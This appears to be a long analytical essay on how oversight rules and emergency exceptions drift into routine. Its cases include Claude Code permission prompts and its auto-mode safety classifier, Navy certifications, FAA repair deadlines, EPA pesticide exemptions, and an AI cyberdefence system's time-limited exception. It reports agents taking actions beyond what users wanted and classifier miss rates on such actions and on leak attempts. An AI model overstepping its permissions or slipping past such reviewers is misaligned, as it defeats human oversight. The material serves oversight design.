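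This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users would notice something dangerous. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the beginning, while more cautious users gave up earlier.

Other figures look more like drift. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let some commands skip the prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. Users made these choices separately, probably to save a few seconds, but together the choices removed much of the human review that the default settings were supposed to provide.

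The security researcher Johann Rehberger predicted this kind of change in a December 2025 essay that applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat language models' output as reliable even though the models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax and may drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

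His explanation of the mechanism is persuasive, and it fits the earlier calculation that 24 uneventful uses prove little. But he does not measure how carefully people checked before or after they relaxed. A 97% approval rate might mean that users no longer read the prompts, or that 97% of the prompts deserved approval. To tell which, someone has to know the right answer to a request before the user sees it.

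### Planting a dangerous request

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 people to do coding tasks with Claude Code. The participants knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because the vendor had changed only the text on the screen.

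Participants refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that people approved, while people refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding people like these to the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

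Participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but people who got through many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue during the session cannot be the main reason participants missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" before the session began.

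They may also have cared less than they would have at work, because they were using a test environment with none of their own files at risk. An engineer responsible for a substation would probably be more careful. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let the agent run for longer without interruption. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, and the test makes it hard to believe that a high approval rate only reflects well-chosen requests.

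### Replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer

In auto mode, Claude Code carries out routine actions, such as reading files, without a check. A separate AI classifier judges riskier actions, first with a quick filter that tends to block when in doubt, then with a more careful review of whatever the filter flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

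Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for both stages together:

| Test | Error | Quick filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allows the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Allows the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

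The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

If the same rates applied to the 1,000 requests at the utilities' company, the two-stage reviewer would catch about eight of the 10 dangerous ones and block about four harmless ones. The careful engineer caught nine, but an engineer who performed like the participants in Anthropic's test would catch one or two. Whether automated review is an improvement therefore depends on how well people were reviewing before, which most companies have never measured.

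The company could also replace the second stage with an engineer. The quick filter would flag about 84 harmless requests and nine dangerous ones. The engineer would be less overloaded, with 93 requests to read instead of 1,000, and refusals would be less rare, because about one in 10 of those requests would deserve refusal. The company would first have to test the filter on control-room actions, because these error rates come from programming.

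Among sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Test attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

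When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, it warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unlike the gradual change in users' settings, this was an open change of policy with published reasons and data. However, the default also applies to people who work on critical systems. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves, which now requires them to remember to switch modes. An administrator can set the mode for a whole organization, which would be safer at the utilities' company than relying on each engineer's memory.

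### Checking whether reviewers are paying attention

The company can plant its own test requests. Five are usually enough to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests has a 92% chance of catching at least four of the five, while one who catches 13.6% has about a 0.15% chance.

Test requests also make refusals less rare. If the company adds 40 dangerous test requests to 1,000 real ones, the share that deserve refusal rises from 1% to 4.8%. The engineers have 40 more requests to read, but they also have a better reason to read each one.

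Approving a test request must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's study, and the company should suspend the tests during a real attack. Some tests should be subtle, such as a request that names the wrong substation, because an obviously dangerous command tests only whether the engineer is reading. Engineers who suspect a test might also refuse a real request without reporting a possible intruder, so they should investigate and report every refused request in the same way until the person running the tests tells them whether it was a test. The company should also count refusals of harmless requests, because engineers could otherwise pass every test by refusing everything.

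Decision times are easier to collect. Most adults need about 30 seconds to read 120 words, so an engineer who approves a request of that length in two seconds has not read it all. That may be fine for a familiar request, but it is more worrying if the engineer spends no longer on an unusual one. A long decision time is little proof of careful reading, since the engineer may have been doing something else.

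Refusal rates are most useful when the company compares different kinds of request. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they were clearly reading some of what they were asked to approve, though they may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another design, not because it was dangerous. If engineers refuse risky and trivial requests at the same rate, as doctors nearly did with allergy alerts, the company should investigate. It should not set a target for refusals, because engineers could meet it by refusing harmless requests at random.

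A second person can also review a sample of approvals. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed some of the "very severe" alerts that doctors had overridden, and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those cases. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. Nearly all the overrides may have been reasonable, or the pharmacists may have become used to them too. The company can check whether its own second reviewers have become used to approvals by including planted requests in their sample.

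The duty officer's drills can also serve as tests. Suppose the company runs one every month, and the officer should refuse the request in half of them. With two real emergencies a year, that makes 14 requests, eight of which should be approved. Officers who approved everything would be right only 57% of the time, and the company would probably find out during a drill.

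## Setting an end date and limiting renewals

Besides reading each request carefully, an approver has to decide how long the approval lasts. Without an end date, an approval can stay in force for years after the emergency ends, like the NASA waivers that went a decade without review. But an end date achieves little if people can keep relying on the approval after it passes, as happened on US Navy ships based in Japan.

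### Expired certificates on Navy ships

On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship. On 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. The two collisions killed 17 sailors.

The Navy certifies crews separately for different kinds of work, such as seamanship and air warfare, and crews based in Japan had to renew each certificate every 24 months. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), presented to Congress by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 37% of the warfare certificates of cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certificates had been expired for at least five months.

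Crews in Japan had too little time to train. The Navy planned for US-based cruisers and destroyers to spend 26% of their time training, but set aside no training time for those in Japan. Staff called the result "train on the margins", meaning that crews trained at sea or in the short gaps between voyages. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the average number of days that cruisers and destroyers in the region spent at sea rose 40%, from 116 in 2015 to 162 in 2016. Commanders wanted more ships for missile defence and exercises, and treated every task as a priority. Repairs also took longer than planned, which left less time for training.

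When a certificate expired and the crew could not soon renew it, they had to write a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The plan described the risk, precautions such as extra supervision, and how the crew would regain the certificate. Senior commanders were then supposed to decide whether the ship was fit for its next task. The Navy intended such cases to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one expired certificate, each covered by a plan.

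The U.S. Navy found that the plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that certificates had expired. Almost all of them listed lack of training time as the cause and new training dates as the remedy. But those dates depended on the same crowded schedule, so crews could easily miss them too.

The Seventh Fleet needed the ships for its missions and also decided whether to use them. No independent organization checked that the Navy was upholding its certification standards. Until the accidents, the ships had been completing their missions, so earlier decisions to send them looked right. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, said pressure had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards", according to Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*.

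### Whether the lapses caused the collisions

The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports that Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certificates and McCain lacked six. The Navy objected that GAO had ignored 12 lower-level qualifications. Both ships had valid navigation certificates, as did the two other Navy ships that had serious accidents in the region that year. The Navy's reviewers concluded that the navigation test was too easy because it did not properly check whether the sailors steering the ship could work with those tracking nearby vessels.

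All four ships had let their surface warfare certificates lapse for between nine and 17 months. The more advanced exercises for that certificate required some of the missing teamwork, so renewing it might have helped, but we can't say it would have prevented either collision. The expired certificates are stronger evidence of drift than of what caused the collisions.

This case also depends less on hindsight than the shuttle cases, because GAO warned about the lack of training time in May 2015, more than two years before the collisions, and recommended a sustainable schedule. The Defense Department agreed and reported that year that it had developed new schedules, but in August 2017 officials told GAO that the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review.

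### What the Navy changed

The Navy cancelled all the risk plans in October 2017, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019). It also inspected ships to check whether they were ready for sea, and changed how it certifies them. Anyone who now wants to operate a ship outside the surface force's rules must notify a four-star fleet commander. The Navy's *Special Report Surface Force Readiness Reforms* also lists a command created in April 2018 to make sure that warships in Japan are ready.

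The new command is probably the more useful of these changes, because it makes someone other than the ships' user responsible for their readiness. Notifying a fleet commander makes a departure harder to hide, but it is weaker than needing permission, and a fleet commander also has missions to complete. These accounts come from the Navy itself, so they are better evidence of what it ordered than of whether expired certificates became rare again.

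### Repair deadlines in aviation

Aviation has a stricter system for a similar problem. An aircraft normally needs all its safety equipment working before takeoff, but grounding it for every fault would be excessive. An airline can ask the FAA to approve a minimum equipment list, which names items that may be broken and the conditions for flying without them. For example, an aircraft might not need a working landing light if it flies only by day. The list leaves out obvious essentials such as engines, which must always work.

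The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes four repair categories. The day someone records the fault doesn't count towards the repair time limit.

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Extension the airline can approve itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
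| D | 120 days | None |

An airline that extends a deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Only the FAA can approve further extensions, and no extension can be longer than the original period. The local FAA office can grant some additional extensions in rare cases, but it must coordinate with the agency's safety standards divisions. If an airline abuses its power to extend deadlines, the FAA can take that power away.

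The airline can therefore fly with a category B fault for at most six days, or a category C fault for at most 20, before it needs an extension from someone outside the company. Without one, the aircraft stays on the ground. By contrast, a Navy ship with an expired certificate could keep sailing while its crew waited for a new training date.

The deadline also makes production pressure a reason to do repairs on time. An airline might otherwise put off a repair to keep the aircraft in service, but it loses the use of the aircraft if it misses the deadline, so the managers who care most about the schedule have a reason to order the spare part. The FAA also expects airlines to plan for parts and staff, and to have supervisors review the reason for each delay and the number of faults on each aircraft.

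This is a good design, but we can't tell from the rules alone whether it works. We would need to know how often airlines ask for further extensions and how often the FAA refuses. The problem is also easier in aviation than in cyberdefence, because a mechanic can replace a part and test it, while an engineer may not be sure that an intruder has gone.

### Pesticide emergencies that return every year

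The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to register a pesticide for a particular use before farmers can use it that way. In an emergency, such as an unexpected insect outbreak, the EPA can allow an unregistered use for a limited time. Many pests come back the next year, and the EPA receives new requests to allow the same use.

The EPA's rules are meant to stop repeated emergency exemptions from replacing the registration of a pesticide use. When someone asks for a repeat exemption, the agency considers progress towards registering that use. According to FindLaw's *Agency review*, it must presume that progress has been insufficient if the use has had an exemption in any three previous years and nobody has submitted a complete application for registration. The threshold is five years if the use has support from IR-4, a public program that helps register pesticides for less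 common crops.

This rule has an advantage over the Navy's plans, under which a crew could always promise to train later, because it depends on whether the applicant has submitted a complete application. However, the EPA can still approve a request when the presumption applies. It only has to consider progress, along with whether there is an emergency and whether the pesticide would do unreasonable harm to the environment.

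The available data on repeat exemptions are old. GAO's *Pesticides*, a summary of testimony given in July 1991, reports that the EPA had granted more than 4,000 exemptions since 1978. In the 1990 fiscal year, the EPA approved almost 80% of repeat requests and let through another 18% by not revoking "crisis" exemptions, so almost 98% succeeded.

The figure shows that having to ask again stopped very few people, but the EPA didn't necessarily ignore the three-year presumption. The figure includes second and third requests, which the presumption would not affect, and many of those pests may have been as serious in the second year as in the first.

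In the late 1970s, GAO listed repeated exemptions for similar uses among the program's weaknesses. GAO's *Pesticides* (1992) reports that emergency exemptions had "become routine" and that they put companies that completed registration at an economic disadvantage. A company that pays for registration may have to compete with one that sells its product under exemptions, which weakens the incentive to complete the registration that would make exemptions unnecessary.

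The EPA later made some renewals easier. Its *Pesticides; Emergency Exemption Process Revisions* (2006) lets certain applicants simply certify that the previous year's emergency still exists. The agency explained in its *Rulemaking for Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process Revisions* (2005) that it wanted to reduce work for applicants and staff and reach decisions faster without weakening protection. It is reasonable not to require the same evidence about the same pest every year, but a shorter form also gives the reviewer less reason to ask why the emergency has lasted so long.

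In 2018, the EPA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency could not show whether its emergency exemptions for pesticides were doing more good than harm. The office's report, *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018), called for measures of the exemptions' effects on health and the environment. Agri-Pulse's *EPA emergency exemption process for pesticides flawed, OIG finds* quotes another finding, that the program lacked comprehensive controls over its exemption data. The following March, in *Acceptance of Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report*, Sheehan (2019) accepted the agency's plans to fix the problems.

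Environmental groups are harsher. In *EPA Watchdog* (2018), the Center for Biological Diversity objects that the EPA "routinely" grants emergency approval across millions of acres, and Beyond Pesticides considers the provision "widely abused". Both groups campaign against pesticides, and the 2018 findings quoted here are about poor measurement, not false emergencies. But GAO, which does not campaign against pesticides, also described the exemptions as routine.

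If the EPA refuses a repeat request, particular farmers may lose this year's crop and will know whom to blame, whereas any harm from approving it is spread over many people and may never be traced to the decision. An approver who has to choose between full renewal and immediate damage will usually renew.

### Why a 72-hour limit is not enough

At the utilities' company, 122 back-to-back uses of the 72-hour exception would cover a whole year. That would take 121 renewals, and how strong an obstacle they are depends on how often the approver refuses.

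Suppose an exception expires after three days unless renewed, and the approver grants 98% of renewal requests, about the rate at which the EPA let repeat requests through in 1990. If each decision is independent, the company would get an average of 49 renewals before its first refusal (0.98 ÷ 0.02), so the exception would last about 150 days. If the approver granted only half of the requests, the same three-day exception would last an average of six days.

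In practice, renewal decisions aren't independent. The tenth renewal may be easier to get than the first, because the approver has already accepted the same reasons nine times. The company might also ask again the day after a refusal. The company therefore needs rules about what happens at the end of each period, who can extend it, how long extensions can last in total, and what the company must do in the meantime.

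### Ending the exception automatically

The company could leave the exception in force until someone cancels it, or set it to expire automatically. Cancellation depends on someone remembering to do it at the end of an exhausting week. If staff forgot after one use in ten and nobody noticed for 30 days, that would add an average of 72 hours to every use (0.1 × 720 hours), doubling the time the AI system spends without approval.

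Automatic expiry avoids this. The company can give the AI system temporary credentials that expire after 72 hours, with the limit enforced by a server that the system can't change. Anyone who wants to extend the exception then has to ask, and if nobody does, the ordinary restrictions return.

When the exception expires, the AI system should keep watching the network and proposing actions, but wait for an engineer to approve them. The expiry also shouldn't leave a substation with half-installed software, so the company could bar the system from starting any change that it can't finish or reverse before the deadline.

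The company could also copy aviation's categories by giving riskier actions shorter time limits. Permission to change software on control equipment might last 24 hours, while permission to disable operators' accounts lasts the full 72. The approver could then renew one permission and refuse the other, which is less drastic than ending the whole exception during an attack.

### Choosing who approves a renewal

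The quickest way to request an extension is to ask the duty officer who approved the first 72 hours, who also knows the attack best. But that officer has already judged the exception justified and may find it awkward to change course. Someone else is more likely to question the original reasons.

Requiring approval from someone more senior at each renewal also makes renewals harder to request, which is partly the intention. A manager who would readily phone the duty officer may hesitate to wake the head of the technical authority. But senior people are often further from the facts and closer to the commercial pressure. The Seventh Fleet's commander, for example, was very senior but also needed the ships. Renewals should therefore go to someone higher in the technical authority or outside the company, as they do in aviation.

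For the utilities' company, the sequence might be:

| Hours since the start | Who approves | What the approver must see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 72 | Duty officer | The attack meets the trigger |
| 72 to 144 | Head of the technical authority | It still does, and the company has called in more engineers |
| 144 to 216 | The same person and the utility's chief engineer | The extra engineers are working, but still can't approve urgent actions in time |
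| After 216 | Nobody at the company | Engineers approve each action |

The company should require renewal requests to arrive at least 12 hours before the deadline. If a request arrives in hour 71, the approver has almost no time to check it and will feel that refusing means abandoning the utility.

### Setting a total limit

The nine-day limit in the table prevents endless renewals, but the company could get around it by letting the exception lapse for an hour, declaring a new emergency and starting again with the duty officer. Repeating this would keep the exception in force for 216 of every 217 hours, or 99.5% of the time.

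A second limit should therefore cover all uses together. For example, the company might allow itself 432 hours in any 12 months for each utility. This is enough for two attacks of the maximum length and is about 5% of the year. The limit should apply to any 12 months rather than to a calendar year, because otherwise the company could use 432 hours in December and another 432 in January.

Any such number is somewhat arbitrary. Managers may start to treat unused hours as an allowance, and a utility that suffers three long attacks in a year would reach the limit through no fault of its own. Still, a company that reaches the limit has to decide openly whether to change its staffing or its ordinary rules.

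### Requiring progress

Airlines have to repair the fault, and pesticide applicants are supposed to work towards registration. The utilities' company can't promise that attackers will go away, but it can reduce its need for the exception by training more engineers to approve actions, closing the route the intruder used, or testing reversible steps so that they can become part of the ordinary rules.

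The company should have to show finished work, because the Navy's plans failed when they allowed new dates for the same missed training. "Two substitute engineers have passed the test" is useful evidence. "Recruitment is under way" is less useful because it could stay true for years.

It could also adopt a presumption like the EPA's. If the company invokes the exception for the third time in 12 months for the same underlying reason, such as too few engineers at weekends, the technical authority would presume that the company is not fixing the problem. Refusals are rare when the only alternative is full approval, so the authority could still approve 24 hours, during which the company must bring in engineers from elsewhere. The authority would grant the usual 72 hours only if the company proved that it had done the promised work and that something else had gone wrong.

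The company also needs a financial reason to make progress. As with pesticide registration, a company that employs enough engineers has higher costs than a rival that relies on its exception. Contracts with the utilities could require the company to pay more for each renewal than it saves on staff. The first 72 hours should be free, so that nobody hesitates over the cost when an attack starts.

### When the limit arrives during an attack

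A fixed limit may expire while an intruder is still on the network. The company would then restore its restrictions at a dangerous moment because of a limit someone set months earlier. An attacker who knew the limit could wait for it to expire.

How much harm this does depends on what replaces the exception. After nine days, the company has had time to bring in engineers from the utility, from contractors or from other shifts. In the earlier example, the AI system took 300 actions in 72 hours, or 100 a day. Approving them at two minutes each would take about three hours and 20 minutes a day, which a few engineers on rotating shifts could easily manage. An attacker who waited until hour 217 would face a slower AI system but a fully staffed control room.

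But the average doesn't show sudden bursts of activity. If the system needed to take 60 actions at once, one engineer would take two hours to approve them all. Steps that the company has already tested and written into its ordinary rules would still happen immediately, and several engineers could divide the rest. Some attacks might still move too fast for engineers to approve each response in time. If one emergency in 50 lasted more than nine days and moved that quickly, a company with two emergencies a year would face such a case about once every 25 years.

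That may be rare enough to accept, but a blackout could do so much damage that the utilities want a way to extend the limit. The utility under attack should then decide, because its customers would suffer from either a successful attack or a serious mistake by the AI system. Its chief executive could authorize 24 more hours at a time, in writing, for named actions on its own network. The company that supplies the AI system should have to tell its other customers each time, since they rely on the same limit.

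This extra provision could become routine, as the Navy's risk plans did. But without it, staff in hour 217 might improvise a workaround with no end date.

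## Counting use and restoring the rule

The utilities' company needs an accurate count to enforce its limits on total hours, repeated uses and renewals. It also needs to know what to do if the count is much higher than the two emergencies a year it expects.

### What to record

The company should log every request to invoke the exception, including those the duty officer refuses. A log of only approved uses would look the same whether the officer had refused ten requests or none.

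| Entry | What to record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, and the evidence for each condition | Duty officer, before the exception starts |
| Approver | Who decided, and why | Duty officer |
| Start and end | When the AI system gained and lost its extra permissions | The server that issues its temporary credentials |
| Actions taken | Each step the AI system took without approval | Network equipment that the AI system cannot alter |
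| Renewals | Who extended the exception, for how long and why | The server and the approver |
| Refusals | The reason, and how staff managed without the exception | Duty officer |
| Near misses | Mistakes that someone reversed, or that did no harm by luck | Network records and staff reports |
| Review afterwards | Whether the use met the trigger, and what the company changed | Technical authority |

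An auditor can use this log to calculate five indicators:

- Uses per qualifying event: the number of uses divided by the number of events that met the trigger, whether or not anyone invoked the exception for them.
- Share renewed: the proportion of uses that someone extended at least once.
- Median duration: the length of the middle use when the auditor sorts them from shortest to longest.
- Refusal rate: the proportion of requests that the approver refused, leaving out drills and planted test requests.
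- Share of reviews completed: the proportion of uses that the technical authority reviewed on time.

The first indicator takes the most work because it includes emergencies that engineers handled under the ordinary rules. Someone in the technical authority should check every confirmed intrusion or disruption against the trigger, preferably without knowing whether the company invoked the exception.

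### Six uses in the second year

Suppose the company used its exception twice in the first year, as expected, and six times in the second. The Poisson distribution can show how surprising this is, because it gives the probability of each count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!.

With an average of two, the probabilities of zero to five uses are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0%, 9.0% and 3.6%. These add up to 98.3%, so the probability of six or more is about 1.7%. Three or more uses would be unremarkable, because the probability is 32%.

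The 1.7% figure is the probability of six or more uses if the company was right to expect two and the uses were independent, not the probability that the company has behaved well. Attacks often aren't independent, because one group may attack several utilities through the same supplier. If attacks always came in groups of three, with the average still at two a year, the probability of six or more would be about 14%. An auditor who checks many companies should also expect some high counts. Among 20 companies like this one, the chance that at least one would reach six is about 28%.

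Six uses are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they don't show whether attacks have increased or approvers have become more lenient. The other indicators might look like this:

| | First year | Second year, more attacks | Second year, looser approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Qualifying events | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Uses per qualifying event | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Requests refused | 1 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
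| Uses renewed | 0 of 2 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Median duration | 48 hours | 50 hours | 80 hours |
| Reviews completed | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The number of uses per qualifying event best separates the two explanations. The other indicators help, but each can mislead. A persistent attacker could also cause longer uses and more renewals, and reviewers might fall behind because they are busy with real attacks. The refusal rate is based on only six requests, and if officers still refused a third of requests on average, they would have a 9% chance of refusing none of the six.

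Even the best indicator, the ratio of uses to qualifying events, can hide unjustified uses. Suppose there were six qualifying events, and the company used the exception for three of them, handled the other three normally, and also used the exception for three false alarms. It would still have six uses for six events, so the auditor should match each use to a particular event.

The reviewers' standard for which events qualify may also have changed over time. To check, the auditor could mix some events from the first year with recent ones, remove the dates, and ask the reviewers to judge them all again. If they now accept events they originally rejected, their standard has fallen.

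### Two uses that keep getting longer

In another version of the company's history, the count never rises:

| Year | Uses | Hours per use | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 | 96 |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 3 | 2 | 144 | 288 |
| 4 | 2 | 216 | 432 |

The AI system spends four and a half times as long without approval in the fourth year as in the first, although every year has two qualifying events and two uses. No use exceeds the nine-day limit, and no year exceeds the annual limit of 432 hours. The median duration and the share of uses renewed would both show the increase.

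The auditor should also check total hours, because a single very long use can leave the median unchanged. If five uses last 10 hours each and the sixth lasts 216, the median is still 10.

The record of actions can show whether the extra time was necessary. If the AI system took its last urgent step in hour 30, the company should explain why it kept the exception in force until hour 216. It may have had a good reason, such as evidence that the intruder was still on the network, but the duty officer should have recorded it at the time.

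### What a flight recorder revealed at Bedford

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had left on the gust lock, which stops the wind from moving a parked plane's control surfaces. They should have moved the controls fully in every direction before takeoff, which would have exposed the problem.

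A recorder on the plane held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, all by the same two pilots. The investigators counted a check as complete if all three main types of control surface had moved from stop to stop, and as partial if one or two had. They found two complete checks and 16 partial ones. Before the other 158 takeoffs, 90% of the total, the pilots had not moved any of the three from stop to stop.

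The operator was unlikely to learn this from staff reports. It employed only the two pilots and a flight attendant, and one of the pilots was also responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures. The operator had passed safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the second auditor did not observe a flight. The NTSB noted that even an auditor on board might not have seen how often the pilots ignored procedures. The flight recorder had been collecting evidence of skipped checks, but no one looked for it because the operator had no program for analyzing flight data.

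The utility company could make the same mistake if it logged every action its AI system took but read the logs only after a blackout. An auditor should ask who reads the logs and when that person last found a problem.

### The industry-wide study

The NTSB could not tell whether these pilots were unusual because it found no data on how often other business crews skipped the check. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out. NBAA (2015) said the NTSB wanted the group to use these checks "as a proxy for overall procedural compliance".

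NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 22,458 flights (15.62%) and no valid check before 2,923 (2.03%), for a total of 17.66%. The NTSB's final report on the crash seems to have made little difference. The share of flights without a complete check averaged 17.66% before the report's release in September 2015 and 17.58% over the following three months.

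Some of the partial checks may reflect how NBAA measured them. It allowed for sensor accuracy, but it could still count a check as partial if the pilot stopped slightly short of full movement. Manufacturers also describe the check in different ways. On the other hand, only 1% of business aircraft operators had a flight data monitoring program. Operators who choose to monitor their pilots are probably more careful than average, so the rate of incomplete checks may be higher among the rest.

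The study suggests that incomplete checks were common but that the Bedford pilots were still extreme, since they omitted the check entirely before 90% of their takeoffs. An average can hide such outliers, because a rate of 2% could mean that every crew skips one check in 50 or that one crew in 50 skips all of them. These problems need different remedies, so the company should break down its own figures by utility and approver. If five duty officers share the work equally, there is less than a 1% chance that any one of them would receive five or more of six requests, so that pattern might mean that managers are waiting for the most lenient officer to come on duty.

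### When people have a reason to hide a use

Once a count leads to charges or a loss of permission, people have a reason to keep it low. Staff could record a use as maintenance or a drill. They could also combine two emergencies into one long use, so that the third emergency of the year appears to be the second. NASA similarly relabelled foam loss without stopping it.

The company can reduce relabelling by counting the hours in which its AI system could take restricted actions without approval, whatever staff called those hours. The count would include "maintenance" on the real network but not drills on a copy. The company should also look for restricted actions covered by neither an individual approval nor an exception. This check would reveal if someone had given the AI system an administrator's password.

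But automatic records rarely show why people departed from a rule. NBAA's researchers used data that did not identify crews or operators. According to the magazine Flying, this anonymity was crucial for participation but left the reasons for the skipped checks largely unknown.

A confidential reporting system can fill some of this gap. A trusted intermediary knows who sent each report and can ask them for details, which isn't possible with anonymous reports, but removes the name before passing the report on. In US aviation, NASA receives such reports from pilots and others, and the regulator does not see who sent them. The company could use an outside body in the same way.

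People will also want to know what happens to them if they report their own conduct. The Bedford operator promised in its manual to investigate reports in a "non-punitive manner", but warned that staff who deliberately ignored procedures could be dismissed. A pilot who admitted to habitually skipping a check could not be sure which would apply.

The company should promise not to punish staff who report their own departures from the rules before the company discovers them, unless they meant to cause harm. It should still count every reported departure and correct the practice. Any financial penalty should fall on the company, because an engineer who could lose a bonus would have a reason to keep quiet.

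Managers can also suppress bad news. Schneier on Security lists factors that John Banja identified in healthcare, including workers' fear of speaking up and leaders who withhold or dilute findings. The intermediary should therefore send its reports to the technical authority and the auditor as well as management.

Counts of reported near misses need careful interpretation because a rise may mean that staff are reporting a larger share of them. Suppose network records show that an AI system took ten mistaken actions in each of two years, and staff reported four of them in the first year and eight in the second. Reports doubled, although the system did not become less reliable. A manager with a target for reducing reported near misses would be penalized for the better reporting.

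### When frequent exceptions show that a rule is bad

If the count is accurate and high, the rule itself may be the problem. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue that work usually goes well because people adjust it to the conditions they face. They distinguish work as its planners imagine it from work as people do it. For example, an emergency doctor who read and applied all of a 50-page guideline for each patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. On this view, six uses of the exception might mean that whoever wrote the approval rule misunderstood how fast engineers can work during an attack.

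Evidence from airlines partly supports them. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, and crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of them. Since airline accidents are rare, most of these departures must have been harmless. But the NTSB also cites industry data showing that crews who depart from procedures are substantially more likely to make errors later.

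The type of rule matters too. Kœnig, Vandangeon-Derumez and colleagues drew on research in a French hospital to distinguish complex rules, which nobody can follow to the letter, from basic rules, such as those for sorting medical waste, which staff are supposed to follow strictly. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves say that well-engineered systems such as aviation need few adjustments, and that people can often postpone the work if conditions are bad.

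Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, criticizes much of Hollnagel's theory but agrees that people must be able to adapt. Drawing on Rasmussen, she argues that they can adapt successfully only if they can tell that something is going wrong, have accurate information in time to act on it, and have some way to intervene.

The Bedford pilots did not meet the first condition, because they skipped the check that would have revealed that the controls were locked. The check may have seemed unnecessary, since a separate mechanism was supposed to limit the throttles while the gust lock was on, but that mechanism let the throttles move three to four times as far as its designers intended.

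At the utilities' company, all three conditions might hold when the AI system disables an operator's account. The operator notices at once and calls an engineer, who can restore the account within minutes. If the company often uses its exception for this step, and the engineers rarely have to reverse it, the approval rule is probably too strict. The conditions are much less likely to hold when the AI system changes software on control equipment. A mistake there might cause no visible trouble for months, so frequent uses without an accident would be weak evidence that approval was unnecessary.

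Leveson also argues that a strict rule can be right even if it sometimes causes harm. Pilots still lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, even though a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and deliberately crashed the plane. The company might likewise keep its approval rule for software changes, even if waiting for an engineer occasionally made an attack worse.

### Changing the rule, adding engineers or withdrawing the exception

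Once an exception has become routine, the company can amend the rule openly, add enough capacity to follow it, or withdraw the exception. The right choice depends on why people kept using the exception, and it may differ from one permission to another.

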